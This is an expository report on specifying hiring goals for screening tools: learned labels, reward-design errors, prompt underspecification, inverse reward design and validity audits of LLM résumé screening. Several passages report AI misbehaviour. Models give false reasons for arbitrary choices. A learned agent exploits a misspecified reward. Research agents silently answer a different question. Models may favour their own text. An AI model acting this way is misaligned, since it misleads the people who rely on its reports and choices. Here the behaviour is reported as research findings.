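Amazon's hiring models could learn to favor men without anyone asking them to, because the company had mostly chosen men before and an objective like "find people like those we chose before" was enough. Deleting gendered words did not change the label the models learned from, which was the company's past choices. The models are now about a decade old, and Amazon never published them, so the case shows how a label can go wrong but not how often this happens.

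### When a tool improves on the decisions it learned from

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) shows that a tool trained on biased decisions may not repeat the bias, although Amazon's experience suggests that it must. The paper finds that the result depends partly on how inconsistent the recruiters were.

In a simple version of his model, recruiters choose repeatedly between two types of candidate. Suppose 60 percent of the stronger type and 30 percent of the weaker type would pass an interview, but recruiters are biased towards the weaker type. On some days they pick the stronger type anyway, for arbitrary reasons. The developer counts a job offer as a success and everything else, including never getting an interview, as a failure. The trained tool then always picks the type with the higher recorded success rate.

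| How often recruiters pick the stronger type | Recorded success, stronger type | Recorded success, weaker type | Interview passes with recruiters choosing | Interview passes with the tool choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 | 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18 | 42% | 60% |
| 20% | 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 | 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24 | 36% | 30% |

With these figures, the tool corrects the bias if recruiters pick the stronger type more than a third of the time. Below that rate, it worsens the bias, because it also removes the occasional cases in which recruiters did pick the stronger type. Under the model, a tool matches past decisions most closely when recruiters were consistently biased, so high accuracy on an employer's old records may be a sign of bias.

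Cowgill tested the idea at a large company hiring software engineers. The developers had trained a tool on several hundred thousand past applications, with "extended an offer" as the label. They ignored that only some applicants had been interviewed, the same error as in the call-centre example. In the experiment, the tool overrode experienced screeners on who got an interview for a random selection of applicants, and neither applicants nor interviewers knew when this had happened.

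Candidates the tool chose but the screeners would have rejected were 14 percent more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than candidates both would have chosen. They were also 18 percent more likely to accept an offer, and once hired they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. Many were people recruiters had treated inconsistently in the past, such as applicants without referrals, prior experience or a degree from an elite college.

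This is strong evidence that a tool can beat the people whose decisions it learned from, even with a flawed label. But it comes from one type of job at one company, which wanted as many qualified engineers as it could find. The results would probably be less favourable where recruiters had almost never selected applicants from a certain group.

### The same label can still select different people

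Li and colleagues trained two models to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed, using data only from people who had been interviewed. One was a standard supervised model. The other also gave extra credit to applicants whose predicted outcomes were uncertain, so that the company would learn more from interviewing them. The researchers then simulated whom each model would have chosen from 39,947 later applications.

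| Who chooses the interviewees | Later hired | Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Company's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Standard model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Model that also values uncertainty | 27% | 24.3% |

The two models' hiring rates are estimates, because many of the people they chose had never had an interview. The researchers inferred those people's chances from interviewed applicants with similar records. This works only if recruiters were not rejecting people for good reasons missing from the data. Two facts support that assumption. Recruiters never met the applicants and saw largely the same information as the models. The company also assigned applications to recruiters at random, and applicants chosen by stricter recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those chosen by lenient ones.

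These models were much better than recruiters at finding people the company would go on to hire. This is narrower than finding people who do the job well, because the company's own interviewers decided who counted as a success. In the small group with performance ratings, higher scores from the models tended to go with better ratings, while higher scores from a model built to imitate the recruiters did not. However, Li and colleagues warn that these data are sparse and highly selected.

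The two models used the same label and had similar hiring rates, but the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees differed almost sixfold between them. An operator who had agreed only on the label would have left the choice between the models to the developer.

### Tools that copy the hiring manager

Parasurama and Ipeirotis give two reasons not to train a tool on the hiring manager's own decisions, even though the manager will like the shortlist it produces.

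Some employers require equal numbers of men and women on a shortlist. If fewer women apply, the tool must accept women with lower scores to fill half the places. A manager who uses the same criteria as the tool will rank many of those women low, even without any bias against women, so the balanced shortlist will have little effect. If the manager uses different criteria, the women's lower scores from the tool matter less and more of them are chosen.

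Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated the size of this effect from 799,108 applications for 3,608 jobs at eight American technology companies. The average correlation between the tool's scores and the managers' was 0.43. In jobs where women were a minority of applicants, they made up 31 percent of the pool, 50 percent of a balanced shortlist and 41 percent of those managers then approved. In engineering the figures were 23, 50 and 36 percent.

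Balancing the shortlist would therefore have had a meaningful effect at the average correlation, but almost none if the tool and the manager had agreed completely. The companies did not impose balanced shortlists, so the later percentages come from simulations, which assume that managers would not change how they judge people in response to the policy.

The other reason, which applies to any employer, is that a second opinion adds less information when it repeats the first. Suppose the tool's score and the manager's each correlate 0.40 with the goal, and the employer adds the two scores. If the scores are uncorrelated, the total correlates 0.57 with the goal. If they correlate 0.43, the total correlates 0.47, and if they are identical it stays at 0.40. Parasurama and Ipeirotis recommend training a tool on job performance and designing it to differ from the manager's judgement. Managers may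 resist this, because a useful tool of that kind would often recommend people they would have passed over.

### What a learned objective does better

To write an objective by hand, an operator has to know which facts about an applicant predict good work. Supplying past records mainly requires knowing what good work is, which most managers understand much better. If employment gaps do not predict performance among the people the call centre has hired, a model trained on their performance can give gaps no weight, whatever the manager believes about them.

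Learned weights can also improve a simple formula. Cowgill found that a short linear formula recovered 70 to 90 percent of the tool's productivity benefit, which fits Dawes's finding that simple weights do well once someone has chosen the right variables. But that formula was hard to find without first building the larger model, which started with more than a million variables per application.

The disadvantage is that fewer people can see what such a tool rewards, whereas a manager can read a written rule such as "no gaps" and disagree with it. Raghavan and colleagues warn that correlations nobody can explain, such as one between reaction time in a game and how long an employee stays, may not hold in other places or over time. Publishing the weights is of limited help because, as Cowgill points out, a tool can penalise inexperience and still help inexperienced applicants if recruiters penalised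 it more.

Many employers also have too few records to train a tool. Raghavan and colleagues describe pre-built assessments that vendors develop from many clients' data. These draw on a larger sample than a small employer has, but may suit its jobs less well. Someone else has also chosen the label, so the employer needs to ask what it was. Alternatively, the employer can use a model small enough for its own data. A call centre with performance records for 40 agents could estimate weights for two variables under Dawes's rule of 15 or 20 cases per variable.

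## Goals written in plain language for a language model

Tools built on language models let an operator describe the person they want in ordinary words, without setting filters or supplying records of past staff. The call-centre manager could type, "Find enthusiastic people with at least three years' experience and no employment gaps." Writing this instruction takes a minute, and colleagues can read it and object to it.

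If the shortlist is poor, the manager may have written the wrong criteria, or the model may have applied the right ones badly. For example, the manager might have asked for three years' experience when that doesn't predict good service, or the model might have overlooked experience that an applicant described in unusual words. A better model would help only in the second case.

### Experts who wrote the wrong objective

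Some of the best evidence about writing objectives comes from AI researchers' own mistakes. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to collect points, and a person writes the reward function that determines how many it gets. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with experience or training in the method, 17 of them doctoral students, to write a reward function for a simple game. The software moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as many turns as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. Participants chose how many points it earned per turn when it was hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither.

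Sixteen of the 30 participants wrote a reward function whose best strategy was not the one they intended. One participant gave −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. With these rewards, the software scores highest by standing at the water and drinking forever, because it earns 0.3 on most turns and avoids the risk of losing points to thirst on a long walk to the food.

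Most participants ranked the four states from worst to best and scored each one accordingly. Few considered how the points would add up over a whole game. Giving one point for every turn without hunger would have worked with any of the available learning algorithms, but nearly everyone added other rewards or penalties.

A participant who tested only an easy layout could also easily miss the errors. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 produced the intended behaviour when the food and water were close together, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

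Participants also tuned their reward functions to whichever algorithm they were using. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 people who had tried several reward functions and settled on one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had discarded a function that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate test of 5,196 reward functions, changing a single setting of the learning algorithm left almost no correlation between the old and new rankings (rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.12).

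One small game can't show how often hiring managers make such errors, and a manager's instruction does not train anything by trial and error. But the participants had advantages that a manager lacks: they understood the software, knew exactly how the researchers would measure success, and could rerun the game whenever they liked. A manager who keeps adjusting an instruction until the shortlist looks right may also be fitting it to one model, which the vendor may soon replace.

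### Criteria that change as people read

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) studied how people without AI expertise design prompts, the written instructions for a language model. According to a summary in *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), people new to the task tended to generalise from single failures and discard prompts that might have been good, even though their software supported systematic testing.

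Rewriting the instruction after one disappointing interview would be a harmful habit in hiring, because even good tools often fail. In Allred's example with a validity coefficient of 0.52, about a fifth of the top scorers still did badly. A manager would see some disappointing interviews even with an excellent instruction.

Shankar and colleagues then studied nine practitioners who used language models at work. Their software, EvalGen, helped participants write criteria for judging a model's output and had them mark sample outputs as good or bad. Participants needed criteria to mark the outputs, but they discovered what their criteria were by marking, which the researchers call criteria drift. Even people who marked some outputs before writing any criteria kept revising them afterwards, and some went back and changed earlier marks. The researchers conclude that nobody can fully settle such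 criteria before looking at outputs.

The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones probably cope better with clumsy wording. Criteria drift depends less on the model, because it comes from people discovering what they want. The call-centre manager would probably write a better instruction after reading thirty applications than before reading any. But if the criteria change halfway through a vacancy, the tool will have judged the early applicants by a different standard, so the manager should either revise the instruction using old applications or rescore everyone at the end. The revisions also may not bring the criteria closer to the goal, because the manager learns from applications which applicants they like, but not how those people would handle calls.

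### What a model does with missing information

Plain-language instructions leave out many requirements, and the model has to fill the gaps. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *What Prompts Don't Say* that models met 41.1 percent of unstated requirements by default. Prompts with missing requirements were twice as likely to get worse results after a change of model or wording, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20 percent. Listing every requirement did not reliably solve the problem, because requirements can conflict and models could follow only a limited number at once.

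The result may not show that a requirement was missing from the instructions. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, with parts of their instructions removed or blurred. When the goal was missing, task completion fell by 57.2 percentage points. When a constraint was missing, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraint fell by 73.0. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) warns that research agents given a vague question may return a well-cited answer to a broader or different question, usually without signalling that anything was missing.

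Neither paper concerns hiring, but a screening tool could easily fail in the same way. If a manager forgets to mention that the job involves early shifts, the tool will still return a full shortlist, which may include people who can't work those shifts.

*Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) compares complete and incomplete prompts for mathematics, medical questions and programming. Complete prompts did better by 10.9 to 95.3 percentage points. Models struggled to notice that information was missing and often answered anyway. The paper concludes that users have to supply the missing information. This is compatible with the 41.1 percent that Yang and colleagues report, because models can plausibly guess requirements that most people share, such as a polite tone, but have no way to guess why people resign from one particular call centre in March.

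### Interviewing the operator

A tool could ask the recruiter for details missing from a request. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive Agent for Requirement-Driven Candidate Sourcing*, describe a system from the company DINQ that questions a recruiter before it searches for candidates. They argue that a request such as "find ML engineers transitioning to research roles in biotech" is an unfinished requirement, because it doesn't specify how senior the candidates should be, how many the recruiter wants or what counts as transitioning.

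TalentTrace is a collection of 691 open-ended hiring requests for testing systems that take hiring goals in plain language. Language models wrote the requests, so the collection is not a sample of what employers ask for. Three models checked each request against seven yes-or-no criteria, including whether the intent is clear, whether a search is feasible and whether someone could verify each constraint. A fourth model settled disagreements. The researchers used several models because individual models' ratings differed so much. On another set of requests, one model gave 86.8 percent a perfect rating and averaged 4.54 out of 5, while another averaged 3.62.

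None of the seven criteria covers whether a requirement is relevant to doing the job well. "At least three years' experience and no employment gaps" would probably pass, because it is clear, searchable and easy to verify. "Good with angry callers" might fail, because a profile seldom contains evidence of it. This kind of check helps catch ambiguity, but it may push operators towards the requirements that are easiest to look up.

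He et al. tested the interview separately, on 40 requests with an average of 6.2 constraints each. They hid half the constraints from the system and let it ask a few questions of a simulated user, a model that had the full request and answered truthfully. Asking questions raised the share of hidden constraints the system recovered from 13.8 to 67.5 percent, and the system did better on 33 of the 40 requests. The largest gain was for geographic constraints, from none to 75 percent.

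The share of all constraints captured, both hidden and visible, rose much less, from 29 to 41 percent. If half the constraints were hidden, these averages imply that the interview lost some of what the first request had stated. The figures also come from a company's report on its own unreleased system.

The simulated user always had a definite goal, whereas a real manager may not. In normal use, the system asks at most four questions, drawn from seven topics: field, pay, location, role, education, experience and number of people. Most of these topics also appear on an ordinary settings page. The system would ask the call-centre manager how much experience they require, but not what a good agent does on a difficult call, which is where a skilled interviewer would start.

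### Treating an instruction as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose in *Inverse Reward Design* that a machine should treat a stated objective as evidence of what its designer wants, rather than as the definition, and should consider which situations the designer had in mind when writing it.

Their example is a robot that crosses terrain to reach a target. Its designer, Alice, expects only grass and dirt, so she writes an objective that rewards reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then meets lava, which her objective does not cover. If it follows the objective literally, it may drive straight in. But an objective with a penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on grass and dirt, so Alice's leaving lava out is not evidence that she thinks it is safe.

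The formal version assumes that people tend to write objectives that work well in the setting they have in mind:

P(stated objective | true goal, setting) ∝ exp(β × V)

*V* is the average value, judged by the true goal, of what the machine would do in that setting if it followed the stated objective. The number β represents how good the designer is at writing objectives. At zero, the designer picks one at random, and the higher it is, the more likely they are to pick the best. Bayes' rule then turns this around:

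P(true goal | stated objective, setting) ∝ P(stated objective | true goal, setting) × P(true goal)

If the call-centre manager writes "no employment gaps", they may object to any gap or only want to avoid people who walk out of jobs. A tool that assigns these goals equal probability could compare this rule with another the manager could have written, "nobody who has walked out of a job".

Suppose all the applicants with gaps whom the manager had in mind had also walked out of a job. The two rules would then have rejected the same people, so the manager's choice of words is no evidence of which goal they had, and the odds stay at 50 percent each. Now suppose the manager was also thinking of people who had taken time off to care for a parent. Let a rule be worth 1 if it fits the goal and 0 if it doesn't, and let β be 2. The chance that the manager would write "no gaps" is e²/(e² + 1), or 88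 percent, if they object to all gaps, and 12 percent if they object only to people who walk out. The probability that the manager meant the rule literally should therefore rise from 50 to 88 percent. How literally a tool should take an instruction depends on which applicants its writer was picturing, but hiring tools seldom collect that information.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine this inference with cautious planning, so the robot avoids anything whose value is uncertain. That makes sense for lava, but in hiring it means rejecting applicants because their history is unusual. The researchers also suggest that the machine request help, which suits hiring much better. The tool could show the manager the applicant who had cared for a parent, so the manager can say whether the rule was meant to cover them.

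The results of Booth and colleagues give the idea some support, since many participants wrote reward functions that worked in easy layouts and failed in harder ones. But the method assumes that the designer is roughly right about familiar cases. It can correct a rule that applies more widely than its writer intended, but it does much less for a manager who wrongly believes that gaps predict bad service, because the rule then expresses exactly what the manager thinks. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) presents a related check that compares a person's preferences between outcomes with those their reward function implies. The paper includes a warning that the result may mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

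There is also an argument for having the model take instructions literally. The reference design in *Can AI Judge You?* does not allow the model to change the employer's rules, partly so that applicants cannot persuade it to. If a model reinterprets "no gaps" on its own, it takes over part of the manager's job and might treat two applicants with the same history differently. The model could apply the rule as written and flag cases where the rule seems to conflict with the stated goal, which would keep most of the benefit of both approaches.

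### Whether models apply the criteria

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested whether language models pick the applicant who better meets a job description. They collected 186 job descriptions for 25 job titles, mostly in technology and sales, and separated each one's required qualifications from its preferred ones. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then wrote a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. They made weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger ones by adding one, two or three preferred qualifications. Because the researchers controlled the differences, they knew which résumé in each pair was better.

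Nine models then compared the résumés in pairs. A model could choose the first, choose the second or abstain. Castleman and colleagues measured how often it chose the better one:

Criterion validity = (pairs in which the model chose the better résumé) / (all unequal pairs)

For the other measure, they reworded a résumé without changing its qualifications and added names, awards or memberships that suggested a different race or gender. A model should treat such a pair as equal:

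Discriminant validity = (pairs in which the model abstained) / (all equal pairs)

"Criterion validity" here measures only whether the score follows the stated requirements. It is easily confused with the validity coefficient, but it does not involve later job performance. In each table cell, the first figure is for résumés that Gemini wrote, and the second is for résumés that Claude wrote.

| Model | One qualification differs | Two differ | Three differ |
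|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | 0.90 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.93 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.88 / 0.82 | 0.96 / 0.94 | 0.98 / 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.97 / 0.93 | 0.99 / 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 / 0.73 | 0.96 / 0.90 | 0.99 / 0.95 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.73 / 0.66 | 0.93 / 0.84 | 0.95 / 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.77 / 0.74 | 0.81 / 0.73 |
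| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.90 / 0.74 | 0.97 / 0.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.77 / 0.66 | 0.88 / 0.76 |

Most of Llama 3.3 70B's errors were abstentions, though it appears to do no better than a coin toss when one qualification differs. On software engineering jobs, averaged over all three levels of difficulty, it chose the better résumé in 72 percent of pairs, abstained in 26 percent and chose the worse one in about 2 percent. For eight of the nine models, abstentions made up at least 84 percent of errors. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which chose the worse résumé in 65 percent of its errors. An abstention does little harm if a person then reads both applications. But many real systems don't allow a model to abstain, so the employer would get a choice the model had little basis for making.

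The models varied more on equal pairs. On résumés for software engineers, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly abstained 99 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 18 percent. When forced to choose, models tended to pick white men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Some models gave a false reason for an arbitrary choice, such as "better formatting" when the two résumés had similar formatting. A manager therefore can't rely on a model's explanation to learn why it preferred a candidate.

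Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also affected scores. One human-written rewording lowered the average score on unequal pairs by 0.06, but Gemma 3 12B's score fell from 0.96 to 0.69, mainly because it abstained more. An operator comparing two phrasings on a model like this might think they had improved the criteria when they had only changed how often it abstained.

Scores were 0.06 lower on average for nurse practitioners than for software engineers, and 0.09 lower when the researchers started from real software engineers' résumés. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Larger and newer ones generally did better, so the best models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

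Castleman and colleagues took the relevant qualifications straight from the job description, so even a perfect score would not answer the manager's main question. If a description required good handwriting, a model could pass only by preferring the applicant who had it.

A better model helps little when the manager's criteria predict the goal poorly. As a rough example, suppose a model's score correlates 0.90 with how well applicants meet the criteria, and meeting the criteria correlates 0.20 with the goal. If the model's errors are unrelated to the goal, its score correlates 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 with the goal. A flawless model would raise this to 0.20, while criteria that correlate 0.40 with the goal would raise it to 0.36 with the same model.

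### "Passion", "culture fit" and résumés by chatbots

Some of the errors Castleman and colleagues counted may have been good judgement. In one pair of résumés, the stronger one differed by a sentence in its summary claiming "technical curiosity and passion for staying current with industry trends". Six of the nine models abstained, which counted as an error. The job description included this quality, but anyone can claim it, and a sensible recruiter might ignore the claim too.

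Models were slightly worse at spotting differences in such soft skills (0.81) than in educational credentials (0.85). They did worst when a qualification appeared only in the résumé's summary (0.66). Giving full weight to a claim of passion rewards applicants for copying words from the advertisement, but ignoring the claim leaves out something the employer asked for. The operator has to decide what counts as evidence of passion, and for many jobs, résumés may not contain any useful evidence of it.

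"Culture fit" gives a model even less information, because applying it requires knowing what the company is like, and the instruction rarely includes that. The model may rely on what its training data associates with the phrase, or on hobbies, former employers and wording that resembles the advertisement. Models sometimes give false reasons for their choices, so a fluent explanation of why someone fits the culture is poor evidence that the model assessed anything the manager would recognise. If the manager means that agents should share difficult calls fairly, the instruction should ask for that.

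Scores may also depend on which model wrote the résumé. Castleman and colleagues used two models to write their résumés partly because earlier research, including a 2025 paper on hiring by Xu, Li and Jiang, suggests that language models may favour text they generated themselves. If they do, an applicant could gain an advantage by happening to use the same chatbot as the employer. That advantage would at best be noise unrelated to the hiring criteria, and rewording the criteria might not remove it.

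Their results don't establish how large the preference is. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse on résumés that Claude had written than on Gemini's, but both résumés in a pair came from the same model, so neither had an advantage. A direct test would give a model the same qualifications written up by that model, by another model and by a person, and record which version it chose.

### The call-centre instruction, rewritten

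The manager's first instruction was "Find enthusiastic people with at least three years' experience and no employment gaps." A better version might add a question to the application form.

> We want agents who solve callers' problems, stay polite when callers are angry, and remain in the job for at least a year. We asked every applicant to describe a time they helped someone who was upset or confused. Give one point if the answer explains what the applicant did, one if it explains how the problem ended, and one if the applicant had to find something out to solve it. Quote the words that earned each point. The example can come from paid work, volunteering or family life. Ignore writing style, years of experience and employment gaps. If an answer is missing or unclear, mark it for me to read instead of guessing.

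| Change | What improves | What remains guesswork |
|---|---|---|
| Three points replace "enthusiastic" | Anyone can check a score against the quoted words | Whether people who describe such an episode well also handle calls well |
| No minimum experience | The applicant with two good years gets a score | Whether experience deserves some weight |
| No penalty for gaps | Time spent caring for a parent costs nothing | Whether some kinds of gap do predict leaving early |
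| Unclear answers go to the manager | The model has an alternative to inventing an answer | Whether the model will notice that an answer is unclear |
| The goal comes first | A reader can compare the criteria with it | How to measure length of stay, which none of the points covers |

The new version is easier for a model to apply faithfully and concerns something closer to the work. It resembles a structured interview question, but the average validity of structured interviews does not apply here, because the studies behind that average mostly involved people answering aloud. An applicant at home can ask a chatbot to write a moving story about an upset customer and include all three points. The manager could ask the question in a short phone call instead, but would then have time for far fewer applicants.

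## Checks that can be made before any applicant is screened

The call-centre manager now has a better instruction but no evidence that the tool will pick better agents with it. Collecting records of how new agents perform would take at least a year, and a small employer may never have enough. Several checks don't need these records, and the quickest takes a few hours of experienced agents' time.

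### Asking people who know the job

A job analysis usually starts with a list of tasks. Someone sits with agents, listens to calls, reads complaints and writes down what agents do in concrete terms, such as "explains to a caller why we have refused a refund". People who know the job then rate how often each task comes up and how much harm results from doing it badly, so that they don't overlook rare but serious calls. For each important task, they list the knowledge, skills and other characteristics it requires.

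The manager then writes each of the tool's settings beside the job requirement it represents. This shows which settings have no basis in the job and which requirements the tool will ignore. Employers may have to do this themselves even when they buy a finished product. Tippins, Oswald and McPhail (2021), in *Scientific, Legal, and Ethical Concerns About AI-Based Personnel Selection Tools*, question whether such tools are based on a job analysis and say that many come with little or no information about how vendors developed them.

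In 1975 the industrial psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple way to count expert opinion. Each rater marks a criterion "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". If *n* of *N* raters choose "essential", then

content validity ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

Lawshe's content validity ratio is 1 if every rater chooses "essential", 0 if half do and −1 if none do. Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, calculated how many raters must choose "essential" before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With ten raters, at least nine must choose it.

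Suppose ten experienced agents rate criteria from the manager's old and new instructions.

| Criterion | Raters who chose "essential" | Ratio | Reaches nine of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays polite with angry callers | 10 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Finds out what is needed to solve a problem | 9 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Enthusiasm | 8 | 0.60 | No |
| Three years' experience | 4 | −0.20 | No |
| No employment gaps | 1 | −0.80 | No |

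Enthusiasm narrowly fails. If all ten raters chose by coin toss, eight or more would choose "essential" 5.5 percent of the time, slightly above the conventional limit of 5 percent. The result also depends on how chance is defined. Ayre and Scally treat each rating as a choice between two options, "essential" or not, while acknowledging that raters have three. If chance means picking one of the three at random, seven votes are enough and enthusiasm passes. An earlier paper, *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio* (Wilson, Pan and Schumsky, 2012), gave a minimum of eight, which Ayre and Scally attribute to a misread spreadsheet function. The manager should therefore not attach much importance to a one-vote difference.

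The rule is strict for small panels, because five, six or seven raters must all agree. But it only requires more agreement than chance would produce, which is a low standard for people who work together. Ten agents trained by the same supervisor may all have learned that enthusiasm matters. Most HR practitioners in the survey by Fisher and colleagues shared several beliefs that the research contradicts, so a panel of them could easily have agreed on those beliefs.

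The ratings would catch the rule about gaps and probably the three-year minimum, which hardly anyone who does the work would defend. They would miss omissions and any mistake that the whole panel shares. Wilson and colleagues distinguish between whether each item belongs on a list and whether the items together cover everything they should, and Lawshe's ratio measures only the first. Every criterion on the manager's list could score 1.00 even if none were related to length of stay. The raters also judge the word "enthusiasm" without seeing how the tool scores it.

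### Writing down what the tool assumes

In *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (2022), Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury propose a form, called a socio-technical matrix, for exposing the assumptions behind a hiring tool. They argue that auditors can confirm that a tool works as intended yet overlook that the intention is badly founded. The form has seven entries: the tool's name, stage in the hiring process, goal, data, function and assumption, and where that assumption came from. For each entry they suggest questions and sources, including sales material, interviews with developers and hiring managers, and historical archives.

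Sloane and colleagues used public information to fill in the form for four commercial screening tools. The table shows five of the entries for two of those tools, plus an invented column for one of the call centre's own settings.

| Entry | Codility | Humantic AI | "No employment gaps" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Assess skill | Assess personality | Find agents who will stay |
| Data | Coding exercises | Résumé, LinkedIn and Twitter profiles | Dates on the résumé |
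| Function | Screens applicants in or out by test performance | Matches a personality profile to the job | Rejects anyone with months missing |
| Assumption | Test performance predicts job skills | Personality predicts job fit | People with gaps walked out of a job and will do it again |
| Origin | Vocational aptitude testing | The idea that personality is stable and predicts performance | Two agents who resigned in the same month |

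Once the manager has written the last column, the assumption is easy to doubt, because people also stop work to recover from an illness or look after someone. The exercise helps catch rules that nobody has thought about since typing them in, but it is much less useful for catching false assumptions that sound reasonable.

The entry on origins is the least useful for judging a setting. Sloane and colleagues trace Pymetrics, which scores applicants on games, back to eugenics through the belief that ability is innate. That history is a good reason to examine such a tool closely, but it does not show whether the scores predict anything. Ability tests have some validity whatever their early advocates believed. Sloane and colleagues call the matrix a proposal and say researchers still need to evaluate whether using it reduces harm.

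### Testing whether the score is stable

Some assumptions are easy to test. If a tool measures personality and personality is stable, an applicant's score should not depend on the format of their résumé. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) tested this on two commercial tools, Crystal and Humantic AI, which infer personality from résumés and online profiles. An employer describes an ideal candidate, for instance by giving Humantic AI the LinkedIn address of a good employee, and the software ranks applicants by how well they match.

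The researchers recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University. Between November 2020 and September 2021, they submitted the students' résumés and profiles repeatedly, changing one thing at a time where they could, and correlated the resulting scores. They required a correlation of at least 0.90. A psychometrics textbook gives this as the bare minimum for decisions about individuals and 0.95 as the desirable standard. Each tool scores several traits, so the table gives the lowest and highest correlations.

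| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn address added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile used instead of the résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |
| Same résumé scored a month later | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn profile scored again after 7 to 10 months | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

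For a few students, Crystal's "steadiness" score roughly doubled or halved when the same résumé was submitted as plain text instead of a PDF. When a résumé contained a LinkedIn address, Humantic AI took its information from LinkedIn and saved a link between that information and the email address on the résumé. A page containing only that email address then received the same personality profile.

File format has nothing to do with personality, so any effect it has on the scores is error. The changes over several months are harder to interpret, since a student might have rewritten their profile or their personality might have changed a little. The correlations of −0.31 to 0.30 come from only the 27 students whose résumés did not mention LinkedIn. The participants were also fairly similar, which tends to lower correlations, and both products may have changed since 2021. Even so, Humantic AI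 let employers rank a person scored from a résumé against one scored from LinkedIn, though the two sources gave almost unrelated results.

A high correlation does not rule out a consistent difference in scores. If every LinkedIn profile scored ten points more than the same person's résumé, the correlation would be perfect, but applicants who sent a LinkedIn profile would rank higher. Rhea and colleagues checked for such differences and found them in several of Humantic AI's traits, but no significant ones in Crystal's.

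They conclude that neither tool is valid for high-stakes decisions. If the errors are random, the damage can be roughly estimated by multiplying the correlation an error-free score would have with the goal by the square root of the actual score's reliability, which is the correlation between repeated measurements. If an error-free score would correlate 0.40 with the goal, the actual correlation is 0.38 at a reliability of 0.90 and 0.20 at a reliability of 0.25. Instability therefore makes a useful score less predictive but not necessarily worthless, although an applicant can still be rejected for sending the wrong kind of file.

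The researchers paid about $3,000 for subscriptions, but an employer that already has a tool needs only time. The call-centre manager could take thirty old applications, save each in two formats, change "dealt with complaints" to "handled complaints", and score every version twice. This would probably expose vague criteria such as "enthusiasm" or "culture fit" if the tool can't judge them consistently. The three-year minimum would pass, as would ranking applicants alphabetically, because the check only tests whether scores are consistent.

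### Testing what the score measures

A stable score may still measure something other than its label suggests. Tippins and colleagues point out that a game or a video interview is only a way of collecting information, and that most formats can measure many characteristics, so no technology is valid in general. Construct evidence usually shows that a score agrees with established tests of the same trait (convergent validity) and agrees much less with tests of unrelated traits (discriminant validity).

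*From Tasks to Traits* (2026) applies this check to a language model. The study used recordings of 363 people in short online group discussions, of the kind employers run at assessment centres, where candidates do exercises while assessors watch. Software transcribed the recordings and separated the speakers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash then rated each person on intelligence, narcissism and the "Big Five" personality traits. Combining several runs of the model gave consistent scores, with reliabilities between 0.75 and 0.92. Agreement with the participants' trait tests was much weaker:

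| Trait | Correlation with the trait test |
|---|---|
| Openness, intelligence | 0.20 |
| Narcissism, extraversion, agreeableness | 0.12 to 0.16 |
| Emotional stability, conscientiousness | 0.07 to 0.11 |

These scores would have impressed an employer that checked only for consistency. The model may not be the main reason they agreed poorly with the personality tests, because ratings by trained people who read transcripts of 100 of the discussions agreed with the tests even less on most traits. A short discussion may reveal little about personality. The study also found that the model did not separate the traits well and that its scores could disadvantage applicants by gender. It concludes that the scores are not good enough to select people on their own, but could be a cheap addition to other measures.

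In a related study, Tobias Härtel had Microsoft's Copilot infer traits from LinkedIn profiles. The scores agreed with the trait measures more than expected by chance, but Copilot rated people too favourably and again did poorly at telling the traits apart. Härtel warns that claiming LinkedIn profiles yield valid personality scores could lead employers to make bad and unfair decisions.

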